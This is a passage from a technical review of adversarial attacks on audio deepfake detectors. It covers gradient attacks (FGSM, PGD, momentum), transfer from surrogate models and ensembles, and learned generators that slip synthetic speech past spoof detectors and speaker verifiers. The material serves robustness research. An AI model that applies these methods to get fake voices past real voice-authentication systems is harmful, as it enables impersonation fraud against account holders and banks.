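Here x is the recording or its spectrogram, y is its true label, and δᵢ is the change to the i-th value of x. An exact solution is infeasible to compute for a large network, so FGSM and PGD both approximate one.

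FGSM treats the loss as a straight-line function near x. If gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises with the i-th value, then:

Loss(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ Loss(θ, x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

The budget limits each change separately, so the attacker can maximise each term of the sum on its own, choosing +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative:

δ = ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε · Σ|gᵢ|. Taking the sign discards the size of the gradient, so a sample that barely affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it strongly. This budget limits each sample separately, so changing one sample doesn't reduce how much the others can change. If the budget instead limited the total energy of δ, the best step would be proportional to g, and most of the change would go to the influential samples.

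Taking the sign of the gradient also helps against a confident detector. When the detector gives the correct class a probability near 1, the loss and its gradient are both close to zero, but the sign still produces a full-sized step unless the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

For a fake, y is "spoofed", and raising the loss raises the detector's score. With two output classes, the attacker can instead lower the loss for the label "bona fide". The two probabilities sum to one, so both methods give the same gradient signs. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* uses the second method.

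PGD, which climbs the loss despite its name, repeats a smaller FGSM step and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇Loss(θ, xₖ, y)))

The step size is α. The clip operation performs the projection by returning any value that has moved further than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value. Large steps can overshoot a peak in the loss, while very small ones may not reach the ε limit before the attack stops. Liu and colleagues divided ε by the number of steps, so ten steps with ε = 1 gave α = 0.1.

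PGD can also stop at a local maximum, where every small step lowers the loss even though a higher maximum exists within the perturbation budget. To reduce this risk, an attacker can run PGD from several random starting points and keep the result with the highest loss. Ten-step PGD run from five starting points needs fifty gradient computations per recording, compared with one for FGSM. Even then, PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the detector is safe within that budget.

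### A linear detector

Suppose a detector's score is a weighted sum of the input values:

s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b

The gradient of the score is w for every input. To raise a fake's score, FGSM adds ε to each input value where wᵢ is positive and subtracts ε where wᵢ is negative, which raises the score by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. No other perturbation within the budget can raise the score more, because wᵢδᵢ is at most ε|wᵢ| for each value, so PGD can at best match FGSM here.

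If the input has 64,000 samples and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, a budget of 0.001 moves the score by 0.64. Random changes of ±0.001 are just as loud, but their effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.0025. Choosing the signs correctly multiplies the effect by about 253, the square root of 64,000. A fair test of an attack therefore includes a harmless change of equal energy. *Watching the Wrong Thing*, an audit of two audio deepfake detectors, includes one for its main attack results.

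If PGD beats FGSM with the same budget, the detector's score must be curved, meaning that its gradient changes as the input moves. A curved loss is not enough. The usual classification loss is a curved function of the score, but for a linear detector the loss gradient always points along the weight vector w or directly against it, so the signs of its components never change.

In a light convolutional network, the gradient passes only through the larger channel of each pair. If a perturbation makes the other channel larger, the gradient switches to that channel and can change abruptly.

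An example with a single input value shows how FGSM can overshoot. Suppose that changing the value by δ changes the score by 4δ − 3δ². The gradient at the start is positive, so FGSM increases the value by the full ε. With ε = 1, FGSM raises the score by 1, while PGD stops near δ = 2/3 and raises it by 1.33. With ε = 2, PGD still raises the score by 1.33, but FGSM steps past the peak and lowers it by 4, which leaves the attacker worse off than with the original recording.

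### How loud a budget is

For an attack on the waveform, the budget converts directly into loudness. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the root-mean-square (RMS) size of the speech samples with that of the perturbation:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(RMS of speech / RMS of δ)

FGSM changes almost every sample by exactly ε, so the RMS of its perturbation is ε. If samples range from −1 to 1 and the speech has an RMS of 0.05, a perturbation with ε = 0.001 is 20 · log₁₀(50) ≈ 34 dB below the speech. PGD changes some samples by less than ε, so its perturbation may be quieter.

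| Change to every sample | Speech at RMS 0.05 | Quiet speech at RMS 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.0005 | 40 dB below | 26 dB below |
| ±0.001 | 34 dB below | 20 dB below |
| ±0.005 | 20 dB below | 6 dB below |
| ±0.05 | Equally loud | 14 dB above |
| ±0.2 | 12 dB above | 26 dB above |

The same ε is therefore much easier to hear in a quiet recording. The case in the last row occurs in published work. In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, Uddin, Farooq and colleagues (2025) ran FGSM with budgets from 0.001 to 0.2 in a benchmark of twelve detectors. An error rate averaged over such a range would mix faint perturbations with ones louder than the voice.

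Published decibel figures do not always measure this ratio. *Pitch Imperfect* (2025) describes an iterative gradient attack on RawNet2 with budgets up to 0.005 and reports an average SNR above 41 dB. A change of ±0.005 in every sample would be 41 dB below the speech only if the speech had an RMS of 0.56, which is implausibly loud. The paper's measure, WADA-SNR, estimates noise from the distribution of sample values in the finished recording, without comparing it with the original. The perturbation may also have been much smaller than the budget allowed.

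Listeners may hear a perturbation even when the SNR is high. SNR is an average over the whole recording, but a waveform perturbation can be just as strong in the pauses, where no speech masks it. The perturbation can also put energy into frequencies where the voice is weak. For this reason, *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026), which tests pre-trained speech models on tasks such as emotion recognition, supplements its standard attacks at 30 dB with one shaped by a model of human hearing.

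### Changing the spectrogram instead

Adding a constant to a log power spectrogram multiplies the power, so a budget of ε limits the ratio by which the power in any cell can change. Loud cells can therefore change much more in absolute terms than nearly silent ones. The perturbation partly follows the loudness of the speech, which helps to hide it.

Liu and colleagues used budgets (ε) of 0.1, 1 and 5 on log power spectra, but they did not give the base of the logarithm. If it was the natural logarithm, these budgets allow changes of up to 0.4, 4.3 and 21.7 dB in each cell. If the spectra were already in decibels, they allow up to 0.1, 1 and 5 dB. Either way, ε = 5 does not correspond to a single waveform budget.

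The attacker must then convert the altered spectrogram back into audio. Liu and colleagues' spectrograms had 863 frequency bands and 600 time steps, or 517,800 cells, computed from about 79,000 audio samples. Each analysis window covered 1,724 samples, about a tenth of a second, and a new window started every 8.1 milliseconds, so each sample affected about thirteen windows.

Because the windows overlap, most altered spectrograms are not the exact spectrogram of any waveform. An attack may raise the energy at some frequency in one window and lower it in the next, even though the two windows share most of their samples. The usual reconstruction combines the altered magnitudes with the original recording's phase (the timing of each frequency's oscillation) and adds the overlapping windows. This averages out some of the inconsistencies, so the new waveform's spectrogram differs from the one the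 attacker designed.

Feeding the altered spectrogram straight into the detector avoids this loss and may make the attack look stronger than it is. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the waveform before testing the detectors, so their error rates include the loss, but they did not measure its size.

An attacker can avoid the problem by computing the gradient with respect to the waveform. Detectors such as AASIST take the waveform as input. For a spectrogram detector, the attacker can backpropagate through the Fourier transform, which is differentiable. Saving the perturbed waveform as a 16-bit file loses little, because a change of 0.001 spans about 33 rounding steps.

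*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Deepfake Audio Detectors and Vocoder Fingerprint Detectors* (2026) ran FGSM, PGD and two other methods against AASIST, applying each separately to the waveform and to spectrogram magnitudes. A fair comparison of attack methods uses the same kind of input for each. If FGSM is run on a spectrogram and PGD on a waveform, a difference in results could come from either the method or the input.

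### The 2019 experiment

Liu and colleagues trained three detectors on the ASVspoof 2019 logical access training set, tuned them on the development set and attacked them on the evaluation set. LCNN-big used the architecture of one of the challenge's best single systems and had 10 million parameters. LCNN-small had a similar design with 0.51 million parameters, and SENet12, a squeeze-and-excitation network, had 0.48 million. The evaluation EERs below are percentages.

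| Detector | No attack | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 1 | FGSM, ε = 5 | PGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN-big | 3.875 | 4.691 | 6.256 | 36.504 | 54.382 | 48.457 | 93.119 |
| LCNN-small | 6.226 | 7.613 | 17.419 | 34.670 | 73.649 | 48.375 | 89.845 |
| SENet12 | 6.077 | 7.737 | 13.896 | 24.936 | 62.681 | 51.626 | 87.220 |

PGD raised error rates more than FGSM in every comparison. Even at ε = 0.1, the smallest budget, it raised LCNN-small's EER by 11.2 points, compared with 1.4 for FGSM. By the argument from the linear detector, the network's score must be strongly curved within that budget.

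Liu and colleagues' PGD raised error rates more than FGSM did, even though their step size put it at a disadvantage. Each value can vary from −ε to +ε around the original, but steps of ε divided by the number of steps can move it by at most ε from its random starting point. On a linear detector, such a run would move the values on average only three quarters of the way from the original to the best limit, so PGD would do worse than FGSM. Larger steps might have produced still higher error rates.

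No detector was consistently the most robust. LCNN-big had the lowest EER under PGD at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, but the highest at ε = 5. SENet12 was the most robust to FGSM at ε = 1 and the least robust at ε = 5. A ranking of detectors at one perturbation budget may therefore not hold at another. Perturbations made using one detector also worked on others.

### Why FGSM stalls near 50%

At ε = 5, all three EERs were between 48% and 52% under FGSM and between 87% and 93% under PGD. FGSM can also push the EER above 50%. On a linear detector, a large enough ε would make every fake score higher than every bona fide recording, which is an EER of 100%.

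The bell-curve model gives a rough measure of how far the attacks moved the scores. LCNN-big's clean EER corresponds to average bona fide and spoofed scores 3.5 standard deviations apart. FGSM changes that gap by 2.8 standard deviations at ε = 1 and by 3.5 at ε = 5. This shift grows by less than a quarter, whereas a linear detector's would grow fivefold. PGD's shift grows from 3.8 to 6.5 over the same range, which puts the average spoofed score well above the bona fide one.

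FGSM uses a single gradient, which is reliable only near the original spectrogram. A large step probably moves the input so far that the signs taken from that gradient no longer help the attack. The input also looks unlike anything in the training data, so the detector may give similar scores to genuine and spoofed speech, which would bring the EER close to 50%. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the stall in all three networks.

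PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step and can change direction. The loss keeps increasing after the detector's decision has changed, because a confidently wrong answer has a higher loss than a narrowly wrong one. The attack therefore keeps pushing scores further past the threshold, until the detector ranks spoofed recordings as more genuine than real ones.

### Which recordings the attackers changed

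Liu and colleagues probably perturbed both spoofed and genuine recordings, though they don't say so explicitly. Their formula uses each recording's own label, so it would push the scores of fakes up and those of genuine speech down, and they describe generating adversarial examples from the evaluation set without limiting this to fakes. They also write that an EER above 85% would reverse the detector's decisions at a threshold set beforehand, which fits an attack on both classes. However, the only recording they discuss individually is a fake that the detector accepted as bona fide.

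The EERs don't show whether an attack shifted the scores of one class or both, because a large shift in one class can produce the same EER as a smaller shift in both. The difference would matter a great deal to an operator. For example, FGSM against LCNN-big at ε = 1 gives an EER of 36.5%. In the bell-curve model, if only the fakes moved, a detector with its threshold at the original EER point would accept about 86% of them and still reject just 3.9% of genuine speech. If both classes moved equally, it would accept 36.5% of the fakes and reject the same share of genuine speech.

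The paper doesn't report either error rate at a fixed threshold, but it gives the minimum tandem cost without an attack: 0.1052 for LCNN-big, 0.1577 for LCNN-small and 0.1737 for SENet12. Even on clean audio, the two metrics order the smaller networks differently, with SENet12 having the lower EER but the higher tandem cost. For attacked audio, Liu and colleagues reported only the EER. Their results therefore show that the attack destroyed the detectors' ability to rank genuine speech above spoofed speech, but not how it would affect a bank whose speaker verifier also has to accept the voice.

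### The listening test

An attack on a fake voice is of little use if listeners can hear that something is wrong. Liu and colleagues tested whether listeners could tell attacked recordings from the originals, using the strongest setting, PGD at ε = 5 against LCNN-big. Five listeners heard 50 randomly chosen pairs of original and attacked recordings. With each pair they also heard a copy of one of the two, and chose the recording that sounded more like the copy. They were right 48.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

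If every listener judged every pair, that is 121 correct answers out of 250, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 55%. Listeners who heard a difference in 9% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score about 54.5%, so the test cannot rule out audible changes in a small share of the recordings. The overall average could also hide one listener who heard the changes better than the others. Liu and colleagues do not describe the listeners' hearing or equipment, and they tested perturbations made for only one of the three detectors.

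The result is also a little surprising given the size of the budget. If ε = 5 allowed changes of 21.7 dB in each cell, listeners would probably notice them unless the reconstruction removed most of the change. The result would be easier to understand if ε were measured in decibels. On either scale, the test applies to the reconstructed sound and is weak evidence about waveform attacks, whose noise doesn't become quieter when the speech does.

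### White-box results on newer detectors

Later experiments confirm that raw-waveform detectors are vulnerable too. *Watching the Wrong Thing* reports that PGD changed AASIST's decision on 91.9% of the ASVspoof 2019 clips it attacked, with the perturbation about 40 dB below the speech.

The purification study attacked public checkpoints of three detectors that take a waveform as input: AASIST and RawGAT-ST, which use graph attention, and Res-TSSDNet, a convolutional network. It perturbed 600 fakes that each detector had caught and left the 600 bona fide recordings unchanged. One version of PGD changed each waveform sample by at most 0.005. The other limited the L2 norm of the whole perturbation (the square root of the sum of squared changes) to 1.0. Over four seconds, that is an RMS of about 0.004, so the two budgets allow perturbations of similar loudness.

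| Detector | Clean EER | Attack success rate, per-sample limit | EER, per-sample limit | Attack success rate, energy limit | EER, energy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.17% | 94.0% | 61.92% | 94.5% | 49.42% |
| RawGAT-ST | 1.25% | 73.2% | 21.04% | 91.2% | 26.47% |
| Res-TSSDNet | 2.17% | 82.5% | 57.49% | 97.8% | 50.08% |

These results show that the EER can be misleading on real detectors. The energy-limited attack got 91.2% of the fakes past RawGAT-ST at its original threshold, yet the EER was only 26.47%. On Res-TSSDNet, the energy-limited attack got more fakes past the detector than the other attack but gave a lower EER. This is possible because the attack success rate depends only on how many fakes cross the threshold, while the EER also depends on how far they go beyond it. The other attack took twenty steps against Res-TSSDNet, compared with ten for the energy-limited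 one, and the extra steps may have pushed its successful fakes further past the threshold.

RawGAT-ST's lower figure under the per-sample limit does not prove that it is safer. The experimenters tuned the number of steps for each detector, using 100 on RawGAT-ST and 20 on the other two. However, a different step size or starting point might have found perturbations that this attack missed.

None of those three detectors uses a self-supervised speech model, and there is less evidence on detectors that do. *When Voices Deceive* tested four detectors: LCNN, SpecRNet, RawNet3, and one that combines wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST. In the white-box setting, FGSM and an energy-limited version of PGD affected all four, but they affected LCNN and SpecRNet most. The study used several metrics because the EER alone cannot show whether an attack makes a detector accept fakes or reject genuine speech.

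An attacker can still compute the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the waveform when the detector uses a large pre-trained speech model. Each gradient takes more compute, since the speech model may have 300 million parameters, about a thousand times as many as AASIST alone. *Training Speech Deepfake Detectors Against Worst-Case Filters* (Alavi, 2026) reports that a white-box attack on one such detector, XLSR-AASIST, raised its EER from 0.5% to 14.0% on ASVspoof 2019 logical access speech and from 11.0% to 37.2% on In-the-Wild.

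Alavi's attack used a learned filter, not FGSM or PGD. It applied one filter, with either 256 or 1,024 adjustable values, to every fake, whereas PGD can choose a separate change for each of a recording's 64,600 input samples. The filter also had no strict loudness limit. The 14.0% figure therefore shows that an attacker can exploit this detector's gradient, but it is not an estimate of the EER under PGD at a given ε.

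Weak results from attacks prepared on other models are not evidence that a detector can withstand white-box attacks. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* warns that such results can make self-supervised singing detectors look safer than they are, because a perturbation that fails to transfer may only have been computed from the wrong model's gradient.

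## Transfer from surrogate models

An attacker who cannot obtain a detector's parameters can run a white-box attack on a different detector, the surrogate, and submit the resulting audio to the target. In published tests, the success rate of such attacks ranges from about 1% to more than 90%. Much of that variation depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target and how far the perturbation exploits quirks specific to the surrogate.

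### Why a perturbation carries over

Two linear detectors are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the surrogate has weights wᵢ and the target has weights vᵢ. FGSM on the surrogate changes each input value by ε · sign(wᵢ), which changes the target's score by:

ε · Σ vᵢ · sign(wᵢ)

If the target's weights are all the same size, only their signs matter. When the surrogate matches a share p of those signs, the target's score rises 2p − 1 times as much as under a white-box attack. In the earlier example with 64,000 samples, white-box FGSM raised the score by 0.64, so a surrogate that matches 55% of the signs raises it by a tenth of that, or 0.064. Random noise of the same loudness typically moves the score by 0.0025. Even this poor surrogate is about 25 times as effective as noise because its slight agreement with the target adds up over tens of thousands of samples.

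Detectors trained on the same data tend to make similar decisions. For example, any network trained on the ASVspoof 2019 training set must learn to detect traces of the same six synthesis and conversion methods. Shared input features also help attacks transfer, because two networks that take the same spectrogram can respond to a change in the same time-frequency bins. Newer detectors often start from the same public pretrained speech model, so their gradients pass through similar layers.

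Different detectors also miss some of the same fakes. *FoeGlass* (2026) looks for ordinary text-to-speech output that a detector misses, without adding any perturbation. In almost all cases, fakes found by attacking one detector fooled the others more often than a baseline set of fakes did. Detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 were harder to fool with speech from the VITS synthesiser, because that dataset already contains VITS speech.

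### Why transfer often fails

A real detector's score is a nonlinear function of its input, and PGD follows the curvature of the surrogate's loss by recomputing the gradient at every step. Some of that curvature reflects real differences between genuine and fake speech. The rest comes from the surrogate's random starting weights or the order of its training data, and another network will not share it. A perturbation that exploits this second kind of curvature has overfitted to the surrogate, much as a network can memorise its training set. It can fool the surrogate every time while barely changing the target's score.

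The target may also process the audio differently from the surrogate. Cropping recordings at another point discards part of the perturbation, and summarising the spectrum in wide bands averages out fine detail. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection*, built a benchmark to examine these effects across different features, extraction settings, and cropping or repetition of recordings. *D-CAPTCHA++* (2024), a study of a system that challenges suspicious callers to perform tasks, concluded that feature extraction hinders transfer between detectors. Most of the audio that did transfer had fooled the surrogate with high confidence. A recording far past the surrogate's threshold can still cross the target's threshold even if the perturbation loses much of its effect.

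Two detectors can have the same design, training data and accuracy and still rely on different parts of the sound. Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me*, examined three public detectors, all built on wav2vec 2.0 and fine-tuned on ASVspoof 2019. For each recording, they searched for a minimal set of frequencies that preserved one detector's decision, then tested the other two on those frequencies alone. Two of the detectors had 94.6 million parameters and 99% accuracy each. One gave the same decision on 88% of the other's minimal signals, but the other did so on only 25% of the first's. Kelly and Chockler suspect that this difference comes from an accident of training, such as the random seed. They tested no attacks, though they suggest that adversarial transfer may be related. If it is, a surrogate that matches the target's published design may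 still be a poor one.

*MixedTruth* reports a recent transfer attack that mostly failed. The target detector, TruMix, judges the voice and the background sound separately, using spectra, the raw waveform and a set of waveform artefacts. The attack ran twenty steps of PGD on a WavLM surrogate with ε = 0.002, aiming for a particular wrong label. Only 1.13% of attempts produced that label while preserving the words and the voice and keeping the perturbation at least 20 dB below the signal. The WavLM surrogate responds mainly to speech, so its gradient is of little use for disguising a synthetic background. The success criterion is also much stricter than in most studies, which count any acceptance of a fake as success.

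### Cross-model tests on small networks

Liu and colleagues attacked each of their three 2019 detectors with audio prepared on the other two. All three learned from the same recordings and took the same kind of spectrogram, so the conditions favoured transfer. The attacks raised error rates in every pairing, but by different amounts:

- Audio prepared on LCNN-big raised the EERs of the two smaller networks more than audio from either of them raised LCNN-big's.
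- Audio from LCNN-big worked better on LCNN-small than on SENet12.
- Between the two small networks, audio from LCNN-small was the more effective.

Liu and colleagues plotted these EERs as curves without listing the values. They concluded that larger models make better surrogates and that attacks transfer more easily between similar architectures.

The evidence for an effect of model size is limited because swapping the surrogate and target changes both at once. LCNN-big was also the hardest of the three models to attack directly with PGD at the two smaller budgets, which may explain part of the asymmetry under PGD. That explanation would not work for FGSM at ε = 1, where LCNN-big had the highest white-box EER. Comparing two surrogates on the same target would separate the effect of the surrogate from the difficulty of attacking the target. The effect of architecture is also hard to isolate,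 because the two LCNNs shared a loss function that SENet12 did not use.

PGD beat FGSM in every white-box comparison and usually, but not always, transferred better. Overfitting to the surrogate would produce this pattern, since FGSM uses a single gradient and has less opportunity to fit features specific to that model.

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection* (2022) reports transfer between a different set of three detectors, LCNN, SpecRNet and RawNet3. LCNN had an average EER of 20.0% on adversarial audio generated with SpecRNet, a compact spectrogram network, and SpecRNet had an EER of 32.4% on audio generated with LCNN. Attacks transferred poorly both to and from RawNet3, which takes the raw waveform. Transfer between LCNN and SpecRNet was about as strong with a different set of spectral features, and the paper attributes this transfer to the two networks' similar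 size.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that model size is not the whole explanation, because LCNN-big worked as a surrogate for SENet12 despite having about twenty times as many parameters. RawNet3's different input could also explain the poor transfer between it and the other models.

### Momentum

The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) tries to reduce overfitting by remembering earlier gradients. At each step it updates a running total g and moves in the direction of the total's signs:

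gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇Loss(θ, xₖ, y) / ‖∇Loss(θ, xₖ, y)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁))

Dividing by ‖·‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values, puts every step on the same scale. The decay factor μ sets how quickly the influence of past gradients fades. With μ = 0 the method reduces to PGD, and with μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally.

Suppose the scaled gradient for one sample is +2, +2, then −1 over three steps, in arbitrary units. PGD reverses direction at the third step. MI-FGSM with μ = 1 sums the three values to +3, so it continues in the positive direction. This is based on the assumption that a direction that persists along the whole path is more likely than a brief reversal to reflect something other detectors have learned, and less likely to be a quirk of the surrogate.

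### Ensembles of surrogates

An attacker can also combine several surrogates, so that their individual quirks partly cancel. The linear model gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose each detector's weights are the sum of a part common to all detectors and a part of its own, both drawn from bell curves, so that any two detectors' weights have a correlation of ρ. FGSM on the average of K surrogates then achieves this fraction of the white-box change in the target's score:

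ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / K)

| Surrogates | Weakly related detectors (ρ = 0.1) | Closely related detectors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 13% | 58% |
| 3 | 16% | 61% |
| 10 | 23% | 67% |
| No limit | 32% | 71% |

Each extra surrogate adds less than the one before, and the fraction cannot exceed √ρ because the target has features that no surrogate shares. One closely related surrogate is more effective than any number of weakly related ones.

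Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures Using Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested ensemble attacks on four countermeasures. They treated each network in turn as the unseen target and generated the adversarial audio using the other three. Their baseline was a logit ensemble, which combines the surrogates' raw outputs and attacks the combination as if it were one network. Their iterative ensemble method, together with MI-FGSM, improved the attack success rate by 4% to 30%, depending on the target.

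These gains are relative, so if the baseline succeeded on half of the recordings, the new method would succeed on between 52% and 65%. The gain comes from combining the two techniques, so it does not show how much momentum contributed.

Training against a second detector can also help when the attacker changes the speech synthesiser instead of the finished recording. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) fine-tuned a vocoder, the component that produces the final waveform, to fool RawNet2. Adding another detector, TSSD, to the training strengthened the attack. The tests covered both detectors and AASIST, the only one not used to train the stronger version.

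### Mimic detectors and trained generators

An attacker who can see the target detector's outputs can collect them for a set of recordings and train a surrogate on them instead of the true labels. The surrogate then learns the target's mistakes as well as its correct decisions, which should make its gradients more similar to the target's. Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker can prepare any number of fakes without querying the target again.

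Kamel and colleagues describe an attack of this kind, SiFMimicEvader, which Hai and colleagues introduced in 2025. It trains a mimic and then alters audio features that do not identify the speaker, so the voice still matches. Its attack success rate was above 90% against RawNet2 and AASIST. Kamel and colleagues add that performance can vary if the target's architecture differs greatly from the mimic's. AASIST begins with a RawNet2-style encoder, so success against both is limited evidence about detectors with other designs, such as those built on self-supervised speech models.

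Farooq, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, trained a generator, a network that takes a recording and produces an altered version in one pass. Its training loss is high when a group of surrogate detectors classifies the output as fake. A discriminator network pushes the output towards realistic audio. The optimisation happens during training, whereas PGD has to optimise anew for each recording.

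The attacks were less effective when the attacker knew less about the detector. Detector accuracy fell from 98% to 26% with full access, from 92% to 54% with partial knowledge, and from 94% to 84% in the black-box setting. Adding a third surrogate made little difference. These figures are accuracies, so the ten-point drop in the black-box setting cannot be converted into a change in EER.

### Transfer between self-supervised singing detectors

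*Escaping the Linearity Trap* reports the most detailed transfer results for self-supervised detectors, but it studies fake singing rather than fake speech. Singing has long vowels, vibrato and a melody, and synthesisers leave different traces in it than in speech, so the percentages may not apply to fake speech.

The study built 24 target detectors by combining eight pre-trained speech models with three detection heads, the networks that turn a model's features into a decision. The surrogates used wav2vec 2.0 Base and WavLM Large with a simpler head. The targets were trained on the training split of a singing dataset, and the surrogates on its validation split. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the three heads, on fakes that the target had detected before the attack. DI-FGSM, the input-diversity method, randomly transforms the audio before computing each gradient so that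 the perturbation does not depend on one exact version of the recording.

| Target's speech model | PGD | MI-FGSM | DI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 47% | 64% | 79% |
| wav2vec 2.0 XLSR (multilingual) | 15% | 26% | 61% |
| WavLM Base | 63% | 66% | 79% |
| WavLM Large | 57% | 21% | 76% |
| HuBERT, smaller version | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| HuBERT Large | 33% | 18% | 62% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | 60% | 64% | 80% |
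| UniSpeech-SAT Large | 55% | 43% | 71% |
| Average | 49% | 46% | 73% |

Momentum helped on five of the eight models but made the attack much less effective on the Large versions of WavLM and HuBERT. The fall on WavLM Large, from 57% to 21%, is especially odd because that model was one of the surrogates. Tuning may be part of the reason, because PGD used the same settings as the study's own attack, while MI-FGSM used settings from earlier audio research. Input diversity improved the average for every speech model.

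The study's explanation is that all these methods follow the surrogate's dominant gradient direction. In a fine-tuned detector, this direction can coincide with the features it learned for spotting fakes, and other detectors can readily reject audio that moves along it. The study calls this the linearity trap.

Its own attack, MARS, replaces the usual classification loss with a comparison of representations. It moves the altered audio's representation closer to the original's in the pre-trained speech model, which mostly encodes what the audio contains, and further from the original's in the fine-tuned detector, which also encodes signs of synthesis. Before each step, MARS makes an exploratory move in another direction. It averaged 89% across the 24 targets.

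MARS clearly transfers better than PGD in this setting, but the evidence for the proposed cause is mixed. Removing the exploratory move in an ablation test lowered the average success rate only from 86.7% to 85.7%, which suggests that the pull and push terms account for most of the attack's success. Yet a separate baseline that directly optimised a combined pull-and-push objective averaged 66% across all 24 targets.

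The singing study used a perturbation budget of ε = 0.01, five times that in *MixedTruth*, which matters when comparing these figures with the failure against TruMix. MARS's success rate rose most steeply between ε = 0.001 and 0.005, and levelled off beyond 0.01. The perturbations were sometimes audible at the larger budget. Listeners with a musical background judged about 75% of the altered clips indistinguishable from the unaltered fakes.

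### When another surrogate helps or hurts

The singing study found that adding a surrogate can weaken the attack, although it never does in the linear model. With WavLM Base and WavLM Large as surrogates, the attack overfitted to that family and reached only 57.1% on the multilingual wav2vec target. The best pair, used in the main experiment, combined models trained in different ways. Wav2vec 2.0 Base learned by picking the right sound out of several candidates, and WavLM Large learned by predicting hidden stretches of audio.

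Pairing WavLM Base, which was trained on English, with the multilingual wav2vec model gave poor results because their gradients conflicted. When increasing an audio sample's value raises one surrogate's loss but lowers the other's, the summed gradient takes the sign of the larger one, and the perturbation may become less effective against both. Adding a third surrogate gave a negligible gain over the best pair. Useful surrogates therefore differ enough to cancel each other's model-specific effects but still rely on similar cues to identify fake recordings.

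### Averages can hide a vulnerable target

A detector's designer might test it with audio from ten surrogates, find that each fools it on 20% of fakes, and report a 20% attack success rate. That average doesn't show what share of fakes could get past the detector with at least one of the surrogates. That share is 20% if all ten succeed on the same fakes, but 89% if their successes are independent.

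*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) tested two attacks on 60 detectors of fake face images. Both attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time with full access to the target. When they used other detectors as surrogates, they succeeded 7.21% and 19.52% of the time, averaged over all the surrogates. The paper also counted an image as vulnerable if either attack worked from any permitted surrogate, excluding surrogates that shared the target's network design or had learned from all of its fake training images. Even with these exclusions, the average success rate by this measure was 64.48%.

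This higher figure is an upper bound for an attacker with that set of surrogates, because it assumes that the attacker knows which version of each image will work, which in practice would require feedback from the target. The average includes many badly matched surrogates that a competent attacker would avoid. Using surrogates with the target's network design raised the first attack's success rate by 22 percentage points, and using surrogates with the target's pre-training raised the second's by 21.

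The percentages come from work on images, and *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023), a study of speech recognition, found remarkable differences between transfer in speech and in images, including in the influence of the data. The statistical point holds for both media, so it applies to the TruMix result, which came from a single surrogate. Attacks built on a better-matched surrogate, or on one chosen from several, might succeed far more often than 1.13% of the time.

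### Success at a threshold and a rise in EER

Among the transfer studies, Liu et al. and the 2022 study of LCNN and SpecRNet report EERs, while Zhang et al. and the singing study report attack success rates. Transfer makes these two measures harder to compare, because a perturbation made for another detector may work very well on some recordings and hardly at all on others.

In the bell-curve model, the detector has an EER of 4% before the attack, and the attacker perturbs only fakes. In one case, the transferred perturbation raises every fake's score by 0.99 standard deviations. In the other, it raises the scores of a random fifth of the fakes by 3.5 standard deviations and leaves the rest unchanged.

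| Effect of the transferred perturbation | EER after attack | Attack success rate at the old EER threshold | Attack success rate at a strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rise for every fake | 10.5% | 19% | 1.7% |
| Large rise for one fake in five | 17.0% | 19% | 13% |

The strict threshold accepts 0.1% of unattacked fakes. The two attacks are equally dangerous at the old EER threshold, even though their EERs differ by more than six points. The first attack more than doubles the EER but almost never succeeds at the strict threshold. An operator who knows only that transferred audio raised a detector's EER to 10.5% therefore cannot tell whether about one attack in five would get through or one in sixty.

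## Learned perturbations and universal filters

PGD computes new gradients for every recording, so attacking 10,000 fakes at ten steps each takes 100,000 gradient computations. A learned attack moves this work into training and doesn't need the detector's gradient afterward. The attacker can train either a generator, as Farooq and colleagues did, or a filter, which applies the same fixed operation to every recording.

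### A joint loss for detector and verifier

To get past a whole voice login, Gomez-Alanis, Gonzalez-Lopez and Peinado (2022), in *GANBA*, trained a generator against the detector and the speaker verifier at once. GANBA extends their earlier adversarial biometric transformation network (ABTN) and uses the same strategy to create attacks. The generator takes the spectrogram of a fake and outputs an altered one, and training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

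Loss = ‖p(x̃) − t‖₂ + β · ‖v(x̃) − v(x)‖₂

Here x is the original fake, x̃ is the altered version, p(x̃) gives the detector's output probabilities for x̃, and t is the output the attacker wants. The x-vector v(x) is a list of numbers that represents the speaker's voice.

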